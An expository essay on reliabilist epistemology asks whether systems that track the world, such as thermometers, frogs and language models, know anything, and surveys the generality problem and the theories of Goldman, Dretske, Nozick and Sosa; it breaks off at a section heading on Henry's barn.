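# Reliability Without Knowledge: Whether a System That Tracks the World Knows Anything About It

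## What the question is and the terms it uses

A thermometer, a frog and a language model can each respond reliably to something outside themselves. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, disagree about whether any of them thereby knows anything about that thing. Some of the disagreement is about what knowledge requires, and some comes from confusing different claims, since people often treat "it works", "it responds to the facts", "it is right" and "it knows" as equivalent.

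### Three systems

When a kitchen warms, the mercury in a wall thermometer expands and the column climbs, so the reading matches the temperature within the instrument's designed range. Hardly anyone would say that the thermometer knows how warm the kitchen is, though a person who reads it may come to know. Yet in his 1973 account of knowledge, David Armstrong likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a reliable thermometer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* recounts. Anyone who likes the analogy has to say what a knower has that the thermometer lacks, and the obvious candidate is belief.

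A frog that snaps at passing flies is a harder case. It correctly judges where the fly is and when to strike. But *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959) reported that a frog chooses its food by size and movement alone, and will starve surrounded by food that isn't moving. The frog depends on a proxy, something that usually goes along with food and that its nervous system may be responding to instead. People do say that animals know things, and a frog that reliably catches flies seems a fair candidate. But its failure to eat motionless food makes it less clear whether the frog could be said to know that there is a fly, or only that something small is moving.

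The third system is a language model, a program trained to predict text. Suppose that it answers "Vienna" when a user asks for the capital of Austria, and is also right about every other country's capital. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on how such models present their claims, argues that they do not have knowledge in the way that people do, because they have no beliefs and no awareness of what they represent. It then sets that question aside and proposes to judge "The capital of France is Paris" as a claim to knowledge, regardless of what goes on inside the model. The paper's contrasting example is a model that tells a customer which day a package will arrive, without access to delivery data. The package may well arrive on that day, but something would still be wrong with the answer, and explaining what requires some terms.

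### Knowing that something is so

A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as "that Vienna is the capital of Austria" or "that there is a fly on the leaf". Propositional knowledge is knowledge that some proposition is true. It differs from acquaintance, as when someone knows Vancouver. Ordinary speech also separates it from skill, as when someone knows how to ride a bicycle, although philosophers dispute how deep that difference goes. Even if frogs know how to catch flies, this settles very little about whether a frog knows that a fly is there.

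According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), whose latest substantive revision dates from January 2026, the best-known analysis lists three conditions. A person knows a proposition exactly when

1. the proposition is true;
2. the person believes it; and
3. the person's belief has justification.

Truth here means only that things are as the proposition describes them, whether or not anyone can find out. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever looks, it may still be true that the coin landed heads. Belief means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking one answer more likely than the others.

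The third condition is that the belief has support, which is usually called justification. This condition is needed because a true belief can lack support. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, did not know that it would. The term "justification" is slightly misleading, because a belief can have support even if the person has never defended it. Most people know that five and five make ten but would struggle to argue for it.

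Philosophers have questioned each condition, and two of their doubts bear on the language model. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge does not require belief. He described a man who takes a history quiz, regards his own answers as guesses, and gets most of them right, including the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that the man had learned the dates and never forgotten them, so he knew the answer without believing it. Other philosophers reply that he did believe it, tacitly, or that he did not know it. The second doubt comes from philosophers who think that "know" has a weak sense which requires only true belief. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The natural way to find out is to count the students who answer "Vienna". A model that gives the right capital would seem to know it in this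 sense, if an answer is good enough evidence of a belief. Most epistemologists who accept the weak sense think there is also a stronger one, which is the sense they are trying to explain.

All three conditions together still seem insufficient for the stronger sense. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, gave two counterexamples. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket without realizing it. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on good evidence, but he does not know it, because his evidence was about Jones's pocket and the coins in his own make the conclusion true.

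Almost all epistemologists accept verdicts of this kind, which are much older than Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, from around 770, in which a thirsty traveller walks towards a mirage and happens to find water under a rock at that spot. In both stories, good grounds lead to a true belief by luck. This suggests looking at how a belief is connected to the fact, as well as how good it looks to the person who holds it. Some of the theories that base knowledge on reliability grew out of replies to Gettier.

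Internalism about knowledge is the view that a knower needs grounds they can access, for instance by reflecting on the evidence. Externalism is the view that knowledge can rest on facts the knower cannot access. The most common externalist proposal is that knowledge depends on a reliable process, a way of forming beliefs that yields mostly true ones in the conditions where it is used. Attentive looking is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. A person with good eyesight can meet the reliability condition without any idea of how eyes work or how often they go wrong. An internalist will also require that person to have grounds they can access, such as how things look to them.

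Internalists and reliabilists disagree about more than the word "justification", which many people take to mean just having reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out that some reliabilists drop the word and say that knowledge is true belief with a suitable link to the truth. An internalist can still demand accessible grounds for knowledge itself. The dispute matters for the frog, which knows nothing if knowing requires the ability to offer grounds. If a reliable link can be enough, whether the frog knows anything depends on whether it has beliefs and what those beliefs are about.

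### Representation, content and target

Discussing belief requires the idea of representation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "representation" to mean a part of a cognitive system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. The content of a representation is what it represents to be the case, and so determines what would make it right or wrong. Beliefs have content, and on many accounts so do far simpler states, such as activity in the brain's visual areas.

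A representation also has a target, the thing or condition it is supposed to be about on a given occasion. Content and target are easy to confuse because they agree when all goes well. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, separated them with the example of a chess program considering a king move. The program anticipates the reply and needs to represent the board as it would stand after both moves. Through some fault, it represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a good move. The target is the position the moves would really produce, but the content is the stalemate. On Cummins's account, error is exactly this mismatch, and it is possible only because different things determine a representation's target and its content. If a state's content were simply whatever the state was responding to, no state could be wrong.

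A state tracks its target if it varies dependably with that target, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the warmth of the room. Tracking in this sense requires no belief or understanding. Robert Nozick (1981) used the word for something stricter, a set of conditions on what a person would believe if the facts were different, and his name will appear wherever the word has that sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026), a recent paper on AI, uses the looser phrase "truth-tracking" for the patterned support that makes a system's outputs likely to be right across neighbouring cases, and explicitly distinguishes it from Nozick's conditions.

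### Success, tracking, truth and knowledge

With these terms one can pull apart four claims about a system:

- its behaviour succeeds;
- its states track something in the world;
- its states are true of the world;
- it knows something about the world.

Behaviour can succeed without tracking. In a place where it never rains, a sprinkler on a timer can keep a garden thriving by watering it every morning. Nothing in the sprinkler varies with the dryness of the soil. It works because the soil is always dry by morning, and it would still run if the soil were wet. Less artificial cases are usually less clear-cut. Some cognitive scientists think a fielder catches a ball by running so that the ball seems to move at a constant speed, which brings the fielder to the right place with no calculation of where the ball will land. If they are right, the fielder needs no inner state that stands for the landing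 point, but still has to track the ball by eye. We therefore always need to ask what a state tracks, since a system may track one thing and succeed at another.

Suppose next that the scale of the kitchen thermometer has slipped, so that every reading is three degrees too high. The readings still rise and fall with the temperature as dependably as before, but they are all false. This is tracking without truth, or reliable misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong in the same way every time and so still varies with the world. The fault may never matter. A cook who has learned by trial and error to open the window when the thermometer reads 28 degrees will keep the kitchen comfortable, even though the actual temperature is then 25.

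Someone could object that for this cook "28" has come to mean 25, so the reading is true after all. The objection is easy to answer for a thermometer, because the people who make and use thermometers have agreed on what the numerals mean. No such agreement covers the states of the frog's brain. To call one of those states false, we first need a way to say what it means, and it is not obvious how to do that.

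People misrepresent reliably too. Cummins mentions that people often mistake voles and shrews for mice, sometimes because they have never heard of voles or shrews. Someone who has never heard of voles may think "mouse" every time they see one, and be wrong every time. Looking more carefully would not help, because they have no concept that would be right. Cummins calls this a forced error.

Truth without knowledge is the most familiar separation of the three, and Bertrand Russell gave the standard short example. Someone who thinks a stopped clock is running looks at it at the one moment when it happens to be right, and so forms a true belief about the time without knowing the time. A similar thing can happen with a language model. Reynolds compares two sources for the statement that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. One is a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and standards that could expose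 a mistake. The other is a model that has only text to go on and gives the same figure because numbers like that are common in documents of that kind. Both statements may be true. Reynolds's point is about whether errors can be detected and corrected, and he does not offer it as a theory of knowledge. But it also identifies the problem with the stopped clock, which would have given the same answer whatever the time was.

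Russell's clock also shows that the four claims are not ordered so that each includes the ones before it. The belief about the time is true, although the clock's hands track nothing. A working thermometer raises a different puzzle, because its readings are true and track the temperature, yet we hesitate to say that it knows the temperature. That hesitation is easy to explain, since the thermometer believes nothing. One of the main disagreements between internalists and externalists is whether a creature or machine that does have beliefs could also track the truth and still lack knowledge.

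These distinctions matter for an argument about evolution. Natural selection favours creatures for what they do, and a creature can do the right thing at the right time if its inner states track the conditions on which its survival and reproduction depend. Whether those states are also true, or amount to knowledge, makes no further difference to which creatures survive. So the survival of a creature's ancestors gives no assurance that its inner states are true or amount to knowledge.

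The same question arises about AI systems because of how developers train them. Training adjusts a network to raise a score on its outputs, and it can reinforce any internal state that helps, whether or not that state is true. The comparison with evolution is inexact, since a language model's score depends at first on how well it predicts what people have written, and many of those people had checked their facts. Reynolds argues that a model can inherit some of the effects of that checking. This does not give the model a way to check anything that has changed since.

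## What it means to call a process or a signal reliable

Anyone who calls a process reliable has to decide which conditions count and which cases of forming a belief belong to the same process. Even the requirement that most of its beliefs be true can be read in more than one way, as the example of a simple signal shows.

### Measuring a signal

Suppose that something in an animal's nervous system works as a predator alarm. On each occasion it either sounds or stays silent, and a predator is either nearby or not. The alarm's sounding is the signal, and the predator's presence is the target. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, we can ask for any of these quantities:

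- The hit rate, P(signal | target), is the share of occasions with a predator on which the alarm sounds.
- The false-alarm rate, P(signal | no target), is the share of occasions without a predator on which it sounds anyway.
- P(target | signal) is the share of alarms that are true.
- Overall accuracy, P(signal and target) + P(no signal and no target), is the share of all occasions on which the alarm sounds if there is a predator and stays silent if there isn't.
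- Mutual information is the amount by which checking the alarm reduces uncertainty about the predator, on average.

The hit rate is the share of predator appearances accompanied by an alarm, while P(target | signal) is the share of alarms accompanied by a predator. They are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the number of times an alarm and a predator occur together.

Mutual information needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If a predator is present with probability p, the uncertainty about it is

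H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Mutual information is the uncertainty before anyone checks the alarm, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I = H(P(target)) − [P(signal) × H(P(target | signal)) + P(no signal) × H(P(target | no signal))].

It is zero when the alarm sounds just as often without a predator as with one.

Now suppose the alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and predators are present on 5% of occasions. Out of 10,000 occasions, a predator will be present on 500, and the alarm will sound on 475 of those. It will also sound on 950 of the 9,500 occasions without a predator, so 475 of the 1,425 alarms, or one in three, will be true. Silence is a much better guide, because a predator will be present on only 25 of the 8,575 occasions when the alarm stays silent.

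Predators are rare, so before anyone checks the alarm, the uncertainty about whether one is present is only 0.29 bits. If the alarm sounds, the uncertainty rises to 0.92 bits, because a predator is now a serious possibility rather than a remote one. If it stays silent, the uncertainty falls to 0.03 bits. Silence is about six times as common as an alarm, so the average uncertainty after checking is 0.16 bits. Checking the alarm therefore removes, on average, about 0.13 of the original 0.29 bits.

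Whether to call this alarm reliable depends on what we want from it. It rarely misses a predator, but most of the times it sounds, there is no predator. Its overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show that it is reliable, because a broken alarm that never sounded would be 95% accurate and carry no information. Mutual information, by contrast, can be high even when a signal is always wrong. An alarm that sounded exactly when there was no predator would carry the full 0.29 bits. Mutual information therefore measures tracking, and a signal can score perfectly on it while consistently misrepresenting its target, as the kitchen thermometer with the slipped scale does.

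For a theory of knowledge, the important figure is usually the proportion of the resulting beliefs that are true. Alvin Goldman, whose 1979 paper gave process reliabilism its best-known form, left the required proportion vague, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it must be well over half. An animal that believed a predator was present at every alarm would fall far short of that. Running away at every alarm might still be sensible, depending on how much harm a missed predator would do.

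### A record or a disposition

The percentages in the example could describe what the alarm has done so far or what it would do if predators came and went. The two can differ. Someone who has guessed ten coin tosses correctly has a perfect record, but we wouldn't expect the eleventh guess to be better than chance.

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, argues that reliability is always a disposition. A thermometer fresh from the factory may be perfectly reliable before anyone has tried it, and an atlas may be reliable even if nobody ever opens it, just as a rubber band is elastic even if nobody ever stretches it. Goldman, by contrast, thought our ordinary idea of justification was vague about whether it concerns actual frequencies or what would happen in possible cases. Alston's view seems clearly right as an account of what people mean by a reliable instrument.

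A track record is still the most direct evidence of a disposition. Alston adds that the recorded cases must be numerous, and varied enough to rule out other explanations of the success. An arithmetic test shows little about someone's ability if every sum is easy. Similarly, a year without false alarms is weak evidence that a predator alarm is reliable if nothing resembling a predator came near it.

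A drawback of the disposition view is that a disposition, unlike a record of what happened, covers cases that never happen, and someone has to say which of those count.

### The same signal in different surroundings

We can't judge reliability across all possible cases, because almost nothing would be reliable across all of them. Alston remarks that a wrong reading on the sun would be no objection to a thermometer. But far smaller changes can matter too. Suppose we move the predator alarm to other habitats and its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay at 95% and 10%.

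| Occasions with a predator | Alarms that are true | Overall accuracy | Uncertainty about predators | Information the alarm carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 90% | 0.05 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 5% | 33% | 90% | 0.29 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 93% | 1 bit | 0.62 bits |

The animal is internally the same in every row, but a belief based on an alarm will almost always be false in the first habitat and usually true in the last. In practice, the hit rate and false-alarm rate would probably change too. If the new habitat contained a harmless animal the size and shape of the predator, false alarms could become much more common.

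A thermometer that cannot read below freezing works as well as any other in a kitchen. In a winter garden, it reads zero whether the air is at minus two or minus fifteen. But it is still right whenever it shows five degrees there, so we can rely on some of its readings and not others in the same place.

Alston proposes that a reliable process would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations "we typically encounter". He admits this is imprecise and that what is typical may change. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, accept the proposal for the sake of argument but ask who "we" are, and whether tiredness or space travel would count as typical. They also note that heightened attention may help people see unusually well in rare emergencies. If emergencies aren't typical, beliefs formed this way might not count as reliably formed.

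Reliabilists disagree about where a process must yield truths to count as reliable. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, asks whether a process is reliable here if it yields truths beside these rocks but not a few feet away. Some of the philosophers he lists judge a process by the environment it is operating in, and others by the environment it evolved or was designed for. On another view, a process should be judged by how it performs in normal conditions, and Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes several attempts to define "normal". Time raises the same difficulty. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so the reliability of believing the forecast depends on the date.

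When we call an instrument or an animal reliable, we may not need to pick one set of surroundings as the right one. A frog's way of finding flies is reliable in a pond where most small moving things are insects, and unreliable in a room where someone is dangling scraps of paper. These claims don't conflict. Knowledge is harder to treat this way, because people want to know whether the frog knows that there is a fly, and "it does relative to ponds" sounds like an evasion.

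### One belief, many processes

Even after we have settled on the surroundings, how reliable a process is also depends on how we describe it. Suppose the animal in the original habitat believes that a predator is near because the alarm has sounded. Beliefs formed by trusting the alarm when it sounds are true one time in three, while beliefs formed by going by the alarm, whether it sounds or stays silent, are true nine times in ten. The animal's belief belongs to both groups. Someone describing the alarm can give both figures, but a reliabilist needs to know which one matters to say whether the belief is justified.

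Conee and Feldman give the best-known statement of the generality problem. They write about justification, but add that their points apply equally to reliabilist accounts of knowledge. In their example, Smith, who can tell common tree species apart, looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. A particular sequence of events in her eyes and brain caused her belief. That sequence happened once and has no success rate, so if anything here is reliable, it must be a type of process to which the sequence belongs.

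The process that produced Smith's belief belongs to many types. She formed a belief by sight, and she formed a belief about a tree from the shape of its leaves. She also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass, and people usually do badly at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. These types have very different success rates, so if reliability determines justification, whether Smith's belief is justified depends on which type we choose.

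The chosen type can be too broad or too narrow, as Feldman had pointed out in an earlier paper. A very broad type, such as "inferring", includes both careful and careless reasoning, and so makes the conclusions of both equally justified. If the type is so narrow that only one belief ever belongs to it, its record will be perfect when that belief is true and a total failure when it is false. Alston replies that the second problem comes from treating reliability as a record, since a process that occurs only once may still be disposed to succeed or fail in other cases. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us which type to choose.

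A reliabilist also cannot choose the type case by case, since anyone could then pick whichever type gave the answer they already favoured. Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule that sorts beliefs plausibly without bringing in some other standard of good belief. A rule that recognised only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might sort beliefs well enough, but it would do so by the quality of the evidence, and reliability would add little.

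The problem also affects some theories that don't mention processes. Sensitivity and safety are two conditions on knowledge that concern what happens in nearby possible situations, and they are usually defined in terms of the method someone used to form a belief. Beddor treats "method" and "process" as interchangeable. If he is right, these theories also need a way to tell one method from another.

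### The main replies and what they cost

Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Many philosophers have tried since.

One reply is to classify processes as people ordinarily do, so that Smith's process is "seeing" and not "seeing on a Tuesday". Conee and Feldman object that ordinary language offers too many types and that they are too broad. For example, a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has, even though both beliefs come from "seeing".

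Later work has weakened the complaint that there are too many ways to sort processes. Beddor describes a 2013 study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For twelve of the sixteen prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up, people's ratings of how reliable the characters' processes were correlated strongly with ratings of how justified the beliefs were. This is some evidence that people sort processes in similar ways, but it doesn't show that their sorting determines justification. A shared verb such as "saw" would also still apply to both the tree and the leaves.

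Mark Heller proposed instead that context picks out the type, since people use the word "reliable" without any such rule. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes happens. If a driver lists three ways of starting an old car and then calls the one that worked today reliable, we know which type he means. But someone who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside may have no process in mind, or the wrong one. Suppose Smith identifies a bird by its song, while Jones assumes she relied on a brief glimpse in bad light. Heller's proposal makes knowledge depend on the thoughts of whoever is talking about it, but whether Smith knows what bird it is surely doesn't depend on Jones's mistake.

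Juan Comesaña (2006) tries to show that everyone already needs a solution to the generality problem. Any theory of justified belief has to distinguish believing something because of good evidence from merely having that evidence, so it needs an account of basing a belief on something. Comesaña argues that reliabilists may use the same notion, and that the relevant type of process is producing a belief that p on the basis of evidence E. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) describes this as solving the generality problem by solving the problem of basing. One drawback is that reliabilists must then wait for an account of basing.

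*Solving the Current Generality Problem* accepts the focus on basing but objects that Comesaña's types are too specific. An argument that Conee and Feldman had used against other narrow types shows the problem. Suppose someone believes that 17 × 24 = 408 because the tea leaves suggested it. On Comesaña's rule, the type is "believing that 17 × 24 = 408 because the tea leaves suggested it". The only belief that processes of this type produce is a truth of arithmetic, so they can never produce a false one. The rule therefore counts the belief as perfectly reliable, and so as justified.

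Goldman has also argued that the problem is not unique to epistemology. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique. He can tell that she is using some reliable process even though he can't specify it. This is a fair point about how we judge reliability, but it helps least in the hardest cases. If Geraldine shot well from the left side of the court and badly from the right, Henry would have to decide whether to count all her shots or only those from one side.

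The most developed replies draw on psychology. Alston suggests that whenever someone forms a belief, a particular function takes certain features of an experience as input and gives the belief as output, and that this function determines the type of process. If Smith responded to the shape of the leaves and ignored the bark, the bark is irrelevant to the type. Conee and Feldman reply that many functions are at work at once. Smith's disposition to go from this leaf shape to "maple" is part of a broader disposition to tell trees by their leaves, which is part of a still broader one to tell trees by their looks.

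Insisting on the narrowest function would also cause trouble for Alston. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones looks at an elm leaf, counts the tiny notches peculiar to elms, and divides by six, his "tree number". He gets nine, which he thinks is the magic number for elms. Only an elm would have given him that input, so his process is as reliable as an expert's if we consider only its input and the resulting belief.

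Lyons avoids this result by taking process types to be algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures for getting from inputs to outputs. Multiplying two numbers by consulting a table is a different process from multiplying them by repeated addition, even if both always give the same answer. By that standard, Jones's numerology is a different process from an expert's recognition of an elm. Lyons further divides algorithms by what he calls parameters, which are psychological variables that systematically affect the processing, such as attention or drunkenness. This lets him say that a belief formed in poor light is less justified than one formed in daylight, even if the person went through the same steps.

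This seems the most promising of the replies, partly because it doesn't depend on how anyone talks about the process, so it could apply to a frog as well as to Smith. But as Lyons says, the types it yields are very different from those people ordinarily use. Nobody can yet list the algorithms behind most everyday beliefs, so for now we would often have to guess at the type, and then at its success rate. Lyons also sets aside the question of which surroundings count. Even a complete list of algorithms and parameters would not settle whether a process that works in one habitat is reliable in another.

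## Theories on which reliable true belief is knowledge

Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside with his son and naming the things they pass. He says, "That's a barn." The barn is in full view, his eyesight is excellent, and he has time to look. Most people would say that he knows it is a barn. Several philosophers have tried to explain why by looking only at how his belief is connected to the barn, without asking whether he could defend it.

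This approach is attractive partly because it allows people to know things they cannot defend. The stock example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but has no idea how she does it. Many people would still say that she knows which chicks are male. The approach also avoids an old regress. If knowledge requires a justified belief, and only another justified belief can justify it, then the demand for justification never ends. Erik Olsson points out that this problem does not arise for someone who denies that knowledge requires justification.

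### Reliable processes

Ramsey proposed the earliest of these theories in *Knowledge*, a short note written in 1929. On this theory, a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain, and obtained by a reliable process. "Certain" here means only that the person fully believes it.

Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, traces the reasoning behind the note to a paper Ramsey wrote three years earlier. Ramsey thought that human minds work by habit, so we should judge a belief by the habit that produced it, and judge the habit by how well it leads to the truth. His example is someone who always concludes that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome. The best degree of confidence for this person is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome, so 90% if nine in ten are. This holds even if the person knows no chemistry and has never counted toadstools.

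Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gives a different argument for considering how people form beliefs. He imagines that Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. What Nelson believes could not have been false, like the product that the tea leaves suggested, but his belief is clearly not justified. Goldman concludes that no principle of justification can succeed if it ignores what causes a belief.

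He then proposes two principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. If a reliable process produces a belief, and that process does not itself start from other beliefs, then the belief is justified.
2. If a process starts from justified beliefs, and is conditionally reliable, then the belief it produces is justified too.

A process is conditionally reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs when it starts from true ones, as good reasoning does. Perception falls under the first principle, so justification can begin with perception and avoid a regress.

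These principles are about justification, but the simplest reliabilist theory of knowledge uses the same idea. On that theory, Henry knows that he is looking at a barn because his belief is true and he formed it by a reliable process, namely looking at a large object in good light.

Goldman then adds that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across any of them yet, and the building he points to is a real barn, but he would also have called a façade a barn. Goldman expects us to take back the claim that Henry knows it is a barn, although Henry's eyesight and evidence are just as good as before.

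The simple theory seems to give the wrong result here, because looking at large objects in good light is still reliable. A defender could describe the process more narrowly, as identifying barns from the road in this district, which is unreliable, but would then face the generality problem. Goldman never claimed that a reliable process was enough for knowledge. He allowed that a justified true belief might fail some further requirement of the kind philosophers had sought since Gettier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1986 book requires the process to be reliable both globally, across its many uses, and locally, in situations close to the one at hand.

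### Ties between a belief and a fact

David Armstrong's 1973 theory is about local reliability. When a good thermometer reads 25 degrees, the laws of physics and the way it is built guarantee that the air around it is at 25 degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong similarly held that a belief that, like Henry's, is not inferred from other beliefs is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature.

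Whether a belief is guaranteed to be true depends on which properties we may include. The look of a barn doesn't guarantee that a barn is there, because no law of nature prevents people from building façades. We would have to add something about the surroundings, such as the fact that there are no façades in the area. But if we could also add that Henry is standing in front of a real barn, every true belief would come with a guarantee.

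Goldman argues that a condition like Armstrong's is too strict even if we consider only realistic possibilities. Suppose that Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves often visit this field, and Oscar tends to mistake wolves for dogs, so his belief that there is a dog in front of him doesn't guarantee that there is one. But surely he can know that the dachshund is a dog, even if he would mistake a wolf for one.

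On Goldman's view, whether Oscar knows depends on whether he could be wrong about something that looked the same to him. Goldman calls a possible situation a perceptual equivalent of the actual one if it would lead the person to the same belief through an experience that is the same in every respect that causes the belief. A wolf is not a perceptual equivalent of the dachshund, because the dachshund's sausage shape and droopy ears are part of what makes Oscar think it is a dog. But suppose Sam recognises Judy in the street, and her identical twin, Trudy, has differently shaped eyebrows. If the shape of Judy's eyebrows plays no part in how Sam recognises her, Trudy is a perceptual equivalent for him despite this difference.

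Leaving out some technicalities, Goldman holds that a person knows by perception that an object has some property if and only if:

1. the object has the property;
2. the person's experience of the object causes the belief that it does, without inference;
3. there is no relevant perceptual equivalent in which the belief would be false; and
4. the person's tendency to form this belief from this kind of experience has an appropriate origin.

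Goldman added the last condition because of another story about Sam, who cannot tell the twins apart until a blow to the head makes him identify a woman as Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole the same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that Sam knows which one he is looking at. Goldman admits that he cannot say exactly what makes an origin appropriate.

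The third condition explains the barn case. When the district is full of façades, a façade is a relevant alternative, and Henry could not tell it from a barn. Goldman leaves open whether a façade would still be a relevant alternative if the only façades were in Sweden. He is drawn to the idea that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle which alternatives are relevant, and that people's choice of alternatives depends partly on what they have just been talking about. That would explain why a lecture on Descartes can make knowledge seem impossible. On this view, there may also be no definite answer to whether Henry knows.

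Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines knowledge using probabilities instead of how things look. Someone knows that a thing has a property if the information that it has the property causes them to believe it. A signal carries that information if the probability that the thing has the property is 1 given the signal and what the person already knows, but less than 1 given only what the person already knows. The part of the signal that carries the information must also cause the belief. Dretske imagines a spy waiting for a courier who will announce himself with a special pattern of knocks. The spy knows that the courier has arrived if the pattern convinces him, but not if any noise at the door would have convinced him.

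Dretske's standard, a probability of 1, is very high. When the predator alarm is silent in its original habitat, the probability that there is no predator is about 99.7%, but Dretske would have to say that the animal still doesn't know it is safe. He had reasons for not accepting a lower probability. If 95% were enough, someone could know each of two unrelated facts without knowing that both are true, since the probability of both might be only about 90%. A lower standard could also imply that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets knows, before the draw, that it will lose, which almost nobody would accept.

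Dretske kept ordinary knowledge possible by treating some conditions as fixed. When we read a voltmeter, for example, we ignore the remote chance that its spring has just changed stiffness. So he also needed to say which possibilities are relevant, and a façade in Sweden poses the same problem for him as for Goldman.

### What someone would have believed

Robert Nozick tried to describe the connection without mentioning causes or looks. As Šuster (2013), in *Tracking without Concessions?*, sets out his theory, a person knows a proposition if and only if:

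1. it is true;
2. the person believes it;
3. if it weren't true, the person wouldn't believe it; and
4. if it were true, the person would believe it.

A true belief tracks the truth in Nozick's sense when the person would not hold it if it were false (his third condition, sensitivity) and would hold it if it were true (his fourth). Someone who reads the correct time from Russell's stopped clock fails the sensitivity condition, because they would have believed it was the same time whenever they looked.

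We test a condition like this by considering situations in which the "if" part holds but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. A dry match would light if someone struck it, even though it wouldn't light if a demon had soaked the box. In the same way, Henry's belief is sensitive in ordinary countryside. If there had been no barn, there would have been a field or a house, and he would not have taken either for a barn.

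Nozick's fourth condition requires that the person would still believe the proposition in slightly different situations where it remains true, so actually believing the truth is not enough to meet it. Nozick considers a country whose dictator has been killed. The newspapers report the death, then print false denials that everyone else believes. One man sees only the first report. He would not have believed that the dictator was dead if it were false, but he could easily have read a denial and stopped believing it, so he does not know that the dictator is dead.

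Nozick also had to mention the method someone uses. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is, even though her family would have told her he was well if he had been ill. We should ask only what she would have believed from looking at him if he had been ill.

The most serious objection to sensitivity is that it violates closure, the principle that if you know something and correctly deduce something else from it, you know that too. Someone with a working thermometer can know that the room is at 22 degrees. It follows that they are not a disembodied brain to which a computer is feeding false experiences of a room at 22 degrees. But if they were such a brain, they would still believe they weren't, so on Nozick's theory they cannot know that they aren't. Nozick accepted this result, and thought it explained why scepticism is tempting while leaving most of our everyday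 knowledge intact.

Saul Kripke showed that closure also fails in more ordinary cases on Nozick's theory. Suppose nobody can build a red façade, and Henry is looking at a red barn. If it weren't a red barn, he wouldn't believe it was one, since no façade could fool him about that. But if it weren't a barn at all, it might well be a white façade, and he would still believe it was a barn. On Nozick's theory, Henry then knows it is a red barn but doesn't know it is a barn. This is much harder to accept than the conclusion that we don't know we aren't brains in vats.

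Necessary truths cause another problem. There is no possible situation in which 17 × 24 is not 408, so we cannot ask what someone would have believed in one. Nozick dropped the third condition for such truths and relied on the fourth. But someone who trusts a fraud with a fixed set of answers, one of which happens to be a correct theorem, would meet the fourth condition without knowing the theorem.

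Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety. In Beddor's formulation, a belief is safe if it is true in the nearest possible situations in which the person forms it by the same method. Sensitivity instead depends on what the person would believe if the proposition were false. In Sosa's example, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive. But bags hardly ever snag, so his belief is safe, and he seems to know where the bag is going.

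Safety also gives a better account of the brain-in-a-vat case. If we are not brains in vats in any situation like ours, our belief that we are not is safe. Šuster proposes keeping sensitivity but testing it only in situations like ours, and argues that sensitivity and safety then amount to the same requirement.

As it stands, however, safety handles necessary truths even worse, because any belief in one is automatically safe. Duncan Pritchard, who had used safety in a 2005 account of luck, later widened the condition to require also that the person's method could not easily have led to a different, false belief. Someone who correctly arrives at a product of 408 by reading tea leaves could easily have arrived at 418, so they do not know the product. This seems the right repair, but it makes it even more important to say what counts as the same method.

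### Henry's barn under each theory

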